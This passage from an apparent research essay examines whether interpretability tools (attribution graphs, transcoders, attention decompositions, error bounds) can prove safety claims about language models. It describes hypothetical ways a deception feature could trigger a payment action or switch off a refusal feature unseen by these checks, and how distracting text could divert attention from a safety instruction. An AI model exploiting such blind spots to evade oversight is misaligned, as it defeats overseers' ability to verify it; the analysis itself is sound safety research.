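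An analyst could instead compute a separate fixed weight for every head. Ameisen and colleagues say these weights would be useful only to someone who understood what determines where each head attends, and would leave out effects that pass through several heads in turn.

### Two graphs that omit the decisive step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token, which is correct but doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another. Small models with only two attention layers can also do this with *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Earlier methods could explain this mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues describe the graph's failure to explain the copying as a kind of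 regression.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing steps. One set of heads copies information about "Aunt" onto the first "Sally" token, which marks it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where these heads used them to compute their attention patterns, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

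They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it instead. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. So even if an analyst showed that one head never carries a piece of information, another head might still carry it.

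The other failure involves a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The model answers B. Its graph leads back to the letter "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that fire on correct answers, and showed through interventions that they play a crucial role.

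Kamath and colleagues then found that the responsible heads generally attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features on option B's tokens and adding them to another option's tokens changed the model's answer. It is still unclear how the model computes the features, because error nodes hide much of their input.

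Every connection in these two graphs may be real, but the graphs leave out connections that matter for a safety claim. The multiple-choice graph is missing the route from "correct answer" to "B" that determines the answer, so someone who relied on the graph could wrongly conclude that the "correct answer" feature has no influence.

### Influence without a connecting weight

A deception feature could affect an action in the same way. Suppose an attention head at the last token can attend to two earlier tokens. One belongs to an instruction not to send a payment, and copying it would contribute −1 to the action feature. The other names the recipient, and copying it would contribute 2. The action feature has no other input and fires when its total exceeds 1.0. The deception feature has zero weight to the action feature, both directly and through anything the head copies. But when it is active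 at the last token, it adds 4 to the head's score for the recipient token. Softmax turns the two scores into proportions.

| Deception feature | Scores (instruction, recipient) | Attention (instruction, recipient) | Input to the action feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | −0.64 |
| Active | 2, 4 | 0.12, 0.88 | 1.64 |

The action feature fires only when the deception feature is active, although every weight between them is zero.

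Kamath and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model whether a banana is yellow and, in another prompt, whether it is red. In both cases, the features that mattered on the "banana" token were mostly generic noun features, along with some for bananas, but different heads carried them. "Concordance" heads attend to "banana" when the color fits, and "discordance" heads attend to it when the color doesn't. The researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input these heads use to compute where to attend, and this alone changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

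Text elsewhere in a prompt can also draw attention away from a token that a feature depends on. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in GPT-2 small that fires at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it attracts attention that would have gone to "://", and the feature activates more weakly. For first-layer features with a distractor like this, the researchers added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of real examples, and activation fell further with each copy. An attacker might similarly add text that draws a head's attention away from an instruction that prevents a dangerous action.

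### A bound that holds for every pattern

Some conclusions do not require knowing where a head attends. Let $v_q = \mathbf{e}_t \cdot W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_q$ be what the head would contribute to target feature $t$ if it attended only to position $q$. Because attention proportions are non-negative and sum to one, the head's contribution is a weighted average of these values, so

$$\min_q v_q \;\le\; \sum_q A_{pq}\,v_q \;\le\; \max_q v_q$$

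In the payment example, the head's contribution must be between −1 and 2, however the features change the attention scores. Changing the pattern can therefore change the contribution by at most 3. If both tokens had the same value, the pattern would not matter. So an analyst doesn't need to explain why a head attends where it does, as long as the values it could copy to the target are close together. A longer prompt doesn't loosen the bound unless it adds a value outside the existing range.

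If the fixed factor $\mathbf{e}_t \cdot (W_O W_V\,\mathbf{d}_s)$ is zero or negative, copying source feature $s$ through that head can never raise the target, because attention proportions and activations cannot be negative. But the source could still raise the target by changing the attention pattern, as the deception feature does in the example.

For a claim about all inputs, the analyst needs the largest $v_q$ that any text could produce. If we ignore normalization, this is easy in the first layer of GPT-2, where $\mathbf{x}_q$ is a token vector plus a position vector. The analyst can compute the value of every token and every position and add the two maxima. In later layers, the analyst first has to bound the output of the earlier heads and MLP layers.

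### Trillions of routes

The bound gets much looser with depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every layer, information can go through one of the 12 heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives

$$13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

routes from the first layer to the last, even without counting the MLP features along the way. A computer that checked a million routes a second would need about nine months.

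The averaging argument still works for each route, meaning each fixed sequence of heads. An average of averages is an average, so a route's contribution can't exceed the largest value that a single starting position could send along it. But the bound on the total is the sum of 23 trillion such maxima, which is an overestimate because the real contributions won't all reach their maxima at once.

Suppose each head can output a vector at most a tenth as long as the longest one it reads. One layer of 12 heads could then increase the maximum length by a factor of $1 + 12 \times 0.1 = 2.2$, and 12 layers by a factor of about 12,900. To keep the total growth below a factor of ten, each head's limit would have to be under 2% instead of 10%. In a real model the heads write in different directions and often partly cancel, so the actual growth should be much smaller, but the analyst would have to prove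 that from the weights before relying on it.

The number of routes is a problem even for a single prompt. To find which heads are responsible for each edge of a graph, Kamath and colleagues placed features at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one layer of attention. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried accumulated larger errors. As a result, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear. Their graphs explain attention better than the earlier ones, but lack the fixed weights that made transcoders attractive for claims about every input.

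### The normalization denominator

Normalization adds another factor that depends on the text. In one common version, each layer divides the residual stream by its root-mean-square size before reading it:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}\,, \qquad \text{effective weight from } i \text{ to } j = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j}{r(\mathbf{x})}$$

The layer also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which an analyst can absorb into $\mathbf{e}_j$. The denominator depends on everything written to the stream so far, so the analyst can't absorb it in the same way. Attribution graphs freeze both the denominator and the attention patterns. Turner and colleagues could write out exact fixed weights for their tiny language model partly because they had trained it without normalization.

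Since $r$ is always positive, a zero weight stays zero and a negative weight stays negative. But the size of every weight changes from prompt to prompt while the features' thresholds stay the same, so a connection too weak to matter on one prompt may be decisive on another.

A feature can also affect another feature through the normalization denominator alone. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and a refusal feature with a threshold of 1.0 reads 1.2 from it after normalization. A deception feature then writes a vector of length 10 at right angles both to the stream and to the direction the refusal feature reads. The stream's length rises to 14.1, the reading drops to 0.85, and the refusal feature switches off, even though the virtual weight between the two features is zero. A single feature would probably not write such a large vector on ordinary text, but an unusual input might activate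 many features whose combined output is that large.

Some evidence suggests that the denominator matters in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the frozen replacement model and the original, the effects several layers later differed greatly in size between the two models, even where their directions were similar. They suspect the frozen denominators are responsible.

Normalization limits a vector in $d$ dimensions to a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, so no text can make a feature's reading exceed $\sqrt{d}\,\|\mathbf{e}_j\|$. This limit holds at every layer and doesn't weaken with depth, but it is very loose. In 4,096 dimensions it is 64 times the typical reading for a random direction, and most thresholds are presumably well below it.

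### Fixed numbers for pairs of features

Explaining an attention pattern means explaining the scores that go into it. A head's score for position $q$, seen from position $p$, is a product of the two residual streams. Writing each stream as a sum of features and multiplying out gives

$$s_{pq} = \sum_{i,j} z_i(p)\,z_j(q)\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

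up to a constant scale. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition *QK attribution*, and used it for the Aunt Sally, multiple-choice and banana examples. They computed it one prompt at a time, but the factor in brackets comes from weights alone, and it is the closest thing attention has to a virtual weight. It has some complications. Normalization rescales both streams, and many models rotate the query and key vectors according to their positions, so a pair of features has a different number for each distance between tokens. There are also a great many pairs: 10,000 features form 100 million for each head.

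A more basic problem is that a token's share of attention depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. A token with a score of 5 gets 98% of the attention against a single competitor that scores 1, but 2% against one that scores 9. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition, and that they have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

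An analyst who could bound a head's attention scores could also bound how much of its attention any one token receives. If every score were between −2 and 2, no token in a 100-token prompt could receive more than about 36% of the head's attention. In a two-token prompt the limit would be 98%, so a claim that relied on a low limit would have to exclude short prompts.

Liu and Deng (2026) made the most direct attempt to use the fixed numbers, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* Using sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they computed a score for every pair of features and every head in the next layer, without running any text through the models. They then applied softmax to these scores as if all the features were competing for attention. They called a feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten other features would receive more than 95% of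 its attention. "Key hubs" were features that would receive a large share of attention from several others.

To test these predictions, Liu and Deng deleted each feature on the prompt that activated it most strongly. They compared the effect with that of deleting another feature that fired at the same position and wrote a vector of similar length. Across their tests, the median effect of deleting a query specialist was 43 to 2,161 times that of deleting the comparison feature, and for key hubs it was 9 to 37 times. This is strong evidence that analysis of the weights alone can identify features that steer attention, including features that match no recognisable token.

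They would be harder to use for ruling a feature out. A feature below the cut-off may still change a pattern, especially together with others. The simulated competition has one feature at each position, while real tokens have many, and it normalizes each feature separately instead of using the denominator from the actual text. The sign of a score doesn't rule a feature out either. In Llama 3.1 8B the average scores were negative in almost every layer, but this doesn't affect how much attention any position receives, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Unlike a negative virtual weight, which excludes a direct route, a negative query-key weight doesn't exclude anything by itself.

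Friedman and colleagues use similar fixed numbers to write rules such as "if the text contains 'If' and the current word is 'then', this feature fires". In GPT-2 small, around 100 rules described most of the features they studied well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. The scores behind a rule are the same for every input, but the rule itself is an approximation because it considers one feature on each token and ignores any others there that could raise or lower the attention.

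Some recent work looks for the relevant directions without a dictionary of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that the model writes into tokens and that attention heads later read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers query-key features without training, but its covariances have to come from a sample of inputs, so the features are not derived from the weights alone.

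### Replacing the attention layers

A transcoder makes an MLP layer readable by replacing it, and researchers have tried to do the same for attention. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a wide replacement layer with many simple heads. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve problems with training the layer. Their *multi-token transcoders* worked better. These learn which information moves between tokens, but they take the attention patterns from the original model, so they can't be used to explain or bound those patterns.

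The same team also tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. With the simplest kind of pair, they struggled to do this accurately using a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. This may mean that attention patterns don't break down into simple pairs, but the researchers presented the results as preliminary and couldn't rule out a fault in their training method.

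*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) presents Lorsa, a working replacement for a full attention layer. It replaces the 12 heads in each layer of the small open model Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which 64 are active on any one token. Each new head reads a single direction $\mathbf{w}_v$ and writes a single direction $\mathbf{w}_o$. Its copying weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is therefore a product of two fixed numbers, $(\mathbf{w}_v \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)(\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}_o)$, and an analyst can find what each head moves almost as easily as what a transcoder feature writes.

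Attention patterns are still difficult to analyze. Performance dropped when He and colleagues tried to simplify the part of each head that determines where it attends, so they kept that part at full size and shared it among groups of 64 heads. Whether a head is active also depends on the input, because only the 64 strongest are used. The replacement leaves a reconstruction error, and early attempts failed to find heads that work together across layers, like those in the Aunt Sally example.

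The same research group has since combined Lorsa with transcoders, so both parts of every layer have a readable substitute. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these "complete replacement models" for Qwen3-1.7B, using components that Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026. For each attention node, the tool lists the pairs of features that led it to attend where it did, which the original graphs did not show. The replacement model's weights are fixed, but the tool still produces a separate graph for each prompt.

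Another option is to train the model to attend to fewer tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on every connection between tokens. Only 0.22% of the possible connections stayed active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, while the loss rose by only a few hundredths. In graphs built with cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads explained most of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

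The averaging bound still holds after this change, with a small adjustment. The method switches connections off after softmax, so the remaining proportions sum to at most one, and a head's contribution may also be closer to zero than any of the values it could copy. But the query and key vectors determine which connections are switched off, and these vectors depend on the input, so a connection that is off for every test prompt could still be on for another.

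## Bounding the replacement model's errors

Even a complete account of attention would support conclusions only about the replacement model. Applying those conclusions to the original model also requires a bound on how much the two models can differ.

Let $f(x)$ be how strongly the original model's residual stream points in the direction that an action feature reads, and let $g(x)$ be the same reading in the replacement. Suppose the analyst has shown from the weights that $g(x)$ never exceeds 0.7 on any input in the set $X$, and that the action needs more than 1.0. The original can't trigger the action either if

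$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le 0.3 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

An average error can't substitute for this limit. An average of 0.01 over a million prompts could mean an error near 0.01 on every prompt, or zero on all but one and 10,000 on the last. The average does imply that at most one prompt in 30 has an error above 0.3, since a larger share would raise the average above 0.01. But this is far weaker than showing that no prompt does, and it holds only for the distribution the prompts came from.

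The gap between average and largest error matters most when the replacement matches the original on sampled text but computes its outputs in a different way, and so lacks *mechanistic faithfulness*. (The same worry applies to circuits that researchers extract from models trained to have sparse weights.)

### How closely current replacements match

In the best-known measurement, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of their 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test passages. To exclude easy tokens, they had kept only passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. Because the original was right on every passage they kept, even a second model of equal ability would score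 below 100%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still gives a figure of about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from a narrow group of tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, so neither number should be treated as a property of the replacement alone.

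Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the features reproduce each MLP layer's output. The average error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model, which had 88 features active per token, and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these are squared errors, like the training loss, the typical error vector is roughly a third as long as the MLP output in the 18-layer model and nearly half as long in Haiku. Errors build up when the whole replacement model runs, because each layer's features are then computed from a residual stream that already contains earlier errors, and training did not include such inputs.

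Two further scores describe attribution graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the *completeness score* as the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* counts only the paths from prompt to output that avoid error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement with a cross-layer transcoder, against 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer ones. The replacement score is lower because a single error node excludes the whole path. If features supplied 90% of the influence at every step, only 59% of the influence along five-step paths would be free of errors.

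A replacement model can score better without having a smaller error. In *Cross-Layer TopK*'s comparison, the design with the second-best replacement score had the worst reconstruction. It used 452 active features per token, while others used 360, so its graph had more feature paths to carry influence.

### What an error node hides

The error that an attribution graph adds back is really a function of the input, and earlier features can change it:

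$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})$$

An error node holds only the value from one prompt, so it can't show which features contributed to it.

Suppose an MLP neuron reads the deception direction and raises the action feature, but the transcoder has no feature for this because the neuron rarely fires. On a prompt where it does fire, the graph will show an error node raising the action feature, with nothing leading into the error node. The map of virtual weights won't show the neuron's effect. The analyst could then report that no path leads from deception to the action, when the path runs through the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to copy. That part can become large on unusual text, as it did on the scrambled request for password-stealing software.

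A graph that is exact for one prompt can still mispredict what happens when the activations change. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the original model and the frozen replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries, which reproduce the layers more accurately on ordinary text, did slightly worse on this test, so adding features may not solve the problem.

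Other results from the same study are more encouraging. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the source feature in the original model. This supports using graphs to find possible mechanisms to test. However, when attention is frozen, an experiment that changes a feature will almost always confirm its direct connections, because the method in effect builds them in. Only the indirect effects, through further features, test whether the graph is right.

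### Low error with the wrong parts

Errors can also cancel, so a replacement model can match the original's final output better than it matches the individual layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders for all four MLP layers of a small language model to match the model's final output rather than each layer's output. The transcoders read the original model's residual stream in one condition and a stream that already contained the earlier transcoders' errors in the other. If each transcoder had faithfully copied its layer, it should have worked about equally well in both. The table gives the increase in loss over the original model's 2.71 nats per token.

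| Training condition | Tested on the original stream | Tested on the stream with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original stream | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Stream with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The transcoders trained on a stream with errors learned to compensate for one another's errors. Some of their weights therefore make corrections that have no counterpart in the original model, and an analyst couldn't tell which ones by reading the weights. Transcoders trained to match each layer's own output, like those of Ameisen and colleagues, are less able to do this.

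A more direct check needs a layer whose true features are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. The neurons were easy to interpret, and each layer's output is by construction a sum of 8 known vectors. They then trained a transcoder on one layer, with the same number of total and active features as the layer itself. Its normalized squared error fell to 0.01, far below the figures for large models. Yet the average cosine similarity between a true output vector and the closest learned one was only 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees.

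This was much better than a sparse autoencoder's 0.465, but it could still invalidate a claim based on missing connections. If a learned vector is 45 degrees away from a true vector of length 1, a later feature that reads at right angles to the learned vector has a virtual weight of zero, but its connection to the true vector could be as strong as 0.71. The score is also an average, so presumably some vectors were recovered well and others badly, and in an ordinary language model nobody can look up which are which.

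### The absolute-value layer

It helps to see an unfaithful transcoder form in a layer simple enough to understand completely. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that replaces every number in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLUs per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If $x_i$ is 0.3, the two terms are 0.3 and 0, and if it is −0.3, they are 0 and 0.3. We therefore know the right features, one for each sign of each coordinate. Olah trained transcoders on inputs whose coordinates were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1, and the transcoders learned these features almost perfectly.

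He then made one point, $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The correct solution needs three active features on $\mathbf{p}$. The transcoder instead learned a "datapoint feature" that recognises $\mathbf{p}$ and writes all of it at once:

$$\mathbf{y} \mathrel{+}= \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

The features for the three separate coordinates also shifted so that they no longer fired on $\mathbf{p}$. This lowers the sparsity penalty because two fewer features are active, but the layer itself does nothing special with $\mathbf{p}$.

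A simplified version shows how wrong the result can be elsewhere. It has only three coordinates, each limited to values from 0 to 1, so the layer just copies its input. One feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$ and writes to the first coordinate, and two more do the same for the other coordinates. The datapoint feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes to all three.

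| Input | Correct output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 |
| (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

On a sample that contains only copies of $\mathbf{p}$ and inputs with a single nonzero coordinate, this transcoder makes no error and uses at most one feature per input. But on (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) it misses the entire output. Its weights also make it look as though each coordinate suppresses the other two, which doesn't happen in the layer.

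Olah found that datapoint features depend on the product of how often the point repeats and how strong the sparsity penalty is. Both conditions are common in practice, since training text is full of repeated passages such as software licences, and every transcoder has some pressure towards sparsity. Finding a feature for a licence doesn't settle whether the transcoder is faithful, because the language model may have memorised the licence too, in which case the feature is correct. Olah also points out that the transcoder's mechanisms can diverge only so far from the original model's, because per-layer transcoders have to match the original after every MLP layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same program.

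### Matching the Jacobian

The layer and the unfaithful transcoder give the same output on $\mathbf{p}$, but they respond differently to small changes. A *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $\mathbf{p}$, the simplified layer and transcoder have

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

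Each of the layer's outputs depends only on its own input, whereas every output of the transcoder depends on all three inputs because only the datapoint feature is on.

Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Here the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing full Jacobians for a real layer would take a huge amount of compute, but multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the absolute-value model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the three affected coordinates stayed slightly inaccurate.

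Matching Jacobians seems to be only a partial remedy, and Olah presents the note as very preliminary. A transcoder can match the model's Jacobian spuriously by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which contribute a lot to the Jacobian while barely activating. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain small accidental effects that a good explanation should leave out. Like any training loss, the method also compares the two Jacobians only on sampled inputs, which is a weakness when the claim is about every input.

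The Jacobians of existing transcoders don't come close to matching those of the layers they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of a Gemma 3 4B layer and its transcoder, and found about 0.3. Nearly all of the agreement came from *neuron features*, which have reading and writing directions close to those of a single MLP neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Superposition might explain some of the shortfall, but it is unlikely to explain a figure that low.

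The same study trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Of the million features in a transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and roughly half of those were neuron features. Most of the features, and therefore most of the virtual weights between them, depend on the random starting point. Two analysts who used different random seeds could therefore prove different lists of missing connections about the same model. The unmatched features may still represent real concepts. For example, transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases that single neurons lacked, though *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* leaves open whether the original model represents such phrases.

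### Why cross-layer transcoders skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders can more easily be unfaithful to the original model, because a feature can write to layers it doesn't read from. Suppose the original model computes B from A in one layer, and C from B in a later one. An early feature that detects the right kind of A can write both B and C directly, so the transcoder needs no features in the later layer to produce C.

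The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because the penalty for an active feature, $\tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}\|\,a)$, depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature with $c\,a = 2$ and one decoder vector of length 1 has a penalty of $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. Adding a second vector of the same length that writes to a later layer increases the joint length to $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty to 0.993. A separate feature in the later layer would add another 0.964, which is 33 times the increase from the shortcut. The shortcut may require a larger number of specialised early features, but the penalty applies only to those active on a given token.

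A network with hand-set weights confirms that training can take the shortcut. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1. First-layer neurons such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$ detect whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. A second-layer neuron fires only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly. With enough pressure towards sparsity, though, it used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer.

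This example complicates safety claims because the transcoder has zero error on every possible input but still misrepresents how the original works. Claims about the network's output would carry over to the original. But an analyst reading the replacement's weights would find no connection from "this pair differs" to the final answer, even though that is the original's only route to the answer. In a larger model, another component might write the same signal, and the original would respond to it while the replacement would not. An error bound therefore lets us transfer claims about what a model does, but it isn't enough on its own to support claims about which features affect which others.

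There is some evidence of shortcuts in real language models. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while per-layer transcoders with otherwise matched training had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence on the top prediction came from features in the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but from all depths about equally with per-layer ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a preliminary finding in two open models that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any real neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a possible case in their example about capital cities, where the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the cross-layer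 graph did not show.

None of this shows which kind of transcoder is closer to the real circuits, which nobody knows. Collapsing a chain into one feature can be accurate. The residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a signal to stop later additions from drowning it out, and a single feature that writes to many layers describes this well. In the disturbance tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the two kinds scored about the same on direction, and errors in the largest per-layer replacements grew slightly faster over several layers. The penalty could also count each layer a feature writes to separately, so that features writing to many layers would no longer be penalized less, although one informal attempt with Qwen 3 found that this changed little.

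### Computing the largest error

One way to get the required limit is to look for the largest error directly. This is less hopeless than it sounds, because normalization keeps the input to each MLP layer inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$, apart from a fixed rescaling. If an analyst could prove that

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\| \le \delta \quad \text{whenever } \|\mathbf{x}\| \le \sqrt{d}$$

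then the limit would hold for every text, and the analyst wouldn't need to know which vectors real texts can produce. In the simplified absolute-value example, the calculation is easy enough to do by hand. Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the largest error occurs at (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) and has a length of about 1.15, although the average on the sample was zero.

For a real layer, an analyst might start by searching for inputs with large errors. A search can show that a transcoder is bad, but the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate how far apart the two can be. Their method splits a model's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces that add up to the original, and estimates which pieces each input needs. If the estimates are right, removing any combination of the other pieces should do little harm. When the researchers weakened those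 pieces at random, the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. They then used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination, and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, as a KL divergence.

| Steps of optimisation | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Stopping the attack after 20 steps would have given a badly mistaken estimate of the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't need to survive every such attack. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand the model, but a guarantee for all inputs has to meet a stricter standard.

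*Differential verification* can prove an upper limit, because it bounds the difference between two networks over a whole region of inputs. *ReluDiff* (2020) explains why bounding each network separately fails. Suppose two identical networks both have outputs between 4 and 10. Their outputs never differ, but the ranges alone show only that the difference lies between −6 and 6, because they don't record that both networks received the same input. Tracking the difference itself through the layers avoids this problem. *NeuroDiff* (2020) does this with tighter approximations, computing limits on the difference between corresponding neurons for all inputs in a box. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) gives sound checks that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than a chosen amount and that both always rank the same output first.

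These tools compute the kind of error bound that a safety claim needs, but nobody appears to have used them on a language model's transcoder. They work best when the two networks being compared have matching neurons, as when one is a compressed copy of the other. A transcoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, and most of those features match no neuron. The features that resemble individual neurons might supply a partial pairing. In one Gemma 3 4B layer, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similar feature for 93% of the neurons once the transcoder had 256,000 features, but the threshold for counting as similar was a cosine similarity of only 0.7.

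The limit would probably also be very loose, because most vectors in the ball correspond to no text, and training a transcoder on text does not optimize it to be accurate on them. The analyst could shrink the region, but would then have to prove that it still contains the vectors produced by every possible text.

Limits for single layers also have to be combined. If every layer adds an error of at most $\delta$ and can stretch an existing difference by a factor of at most $1 + L$, then after $n$ layers the total error is at most

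$$\delta\,\frac{(1+L)^n - 1}{L}$$

For 18 layers, this is about 46 times $\delta$ when $L$ is 0.1 and nearly 3,000 times $\delta$ when $L$ is 0.5. If the action feature's encoder vector has length 1, staying within the margin of 0.3 from the start of this section requires the error in each layer to be at most 0.0065 when $L$ is 0.1 and 0.0001 when $L$ is 0.5. As with the attention heads, a proof can't assume that some of these errors cancel.

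### Deploying the replacement

The other option is to release the replacement model itself, similar to the earlier suggestion of running only the understood part of a model. Its faithfulness to the original model would then no longer matter. The compensation that Bushnaq and colleagues found among their transcoders would be harmless, and even welcome, because the developer would only care whether the whole system worked.

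The replacement model is less capable than the original. Even a small rise in loss can represent a large part of a model's training, because progress slows towards the end. Researchers therefore sometimes report *pretraining compute recovered*, the share of the original's training compute needed to reach the replacement's loss. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for GPT-4 when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations at a single layer. Replacing the activations at every layer would presumably lower the figure further. Their own method, applied to the whole of a much smaller model, recovered between 8% and 27% when the pieces it classed as unnecessary were weakened or removed. Their transcoders that worked best together raised the loss by 0.32, which corresponds to recovering a little under 8%.

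A developer who had spent heavily to train a leading model would be very reluctant to release one that performed as if training had stopped a tenth of the way through. But a very large model can be useful even after a tenth of its training, so a company might accept the weaker model for a narrow task such as approving payments.

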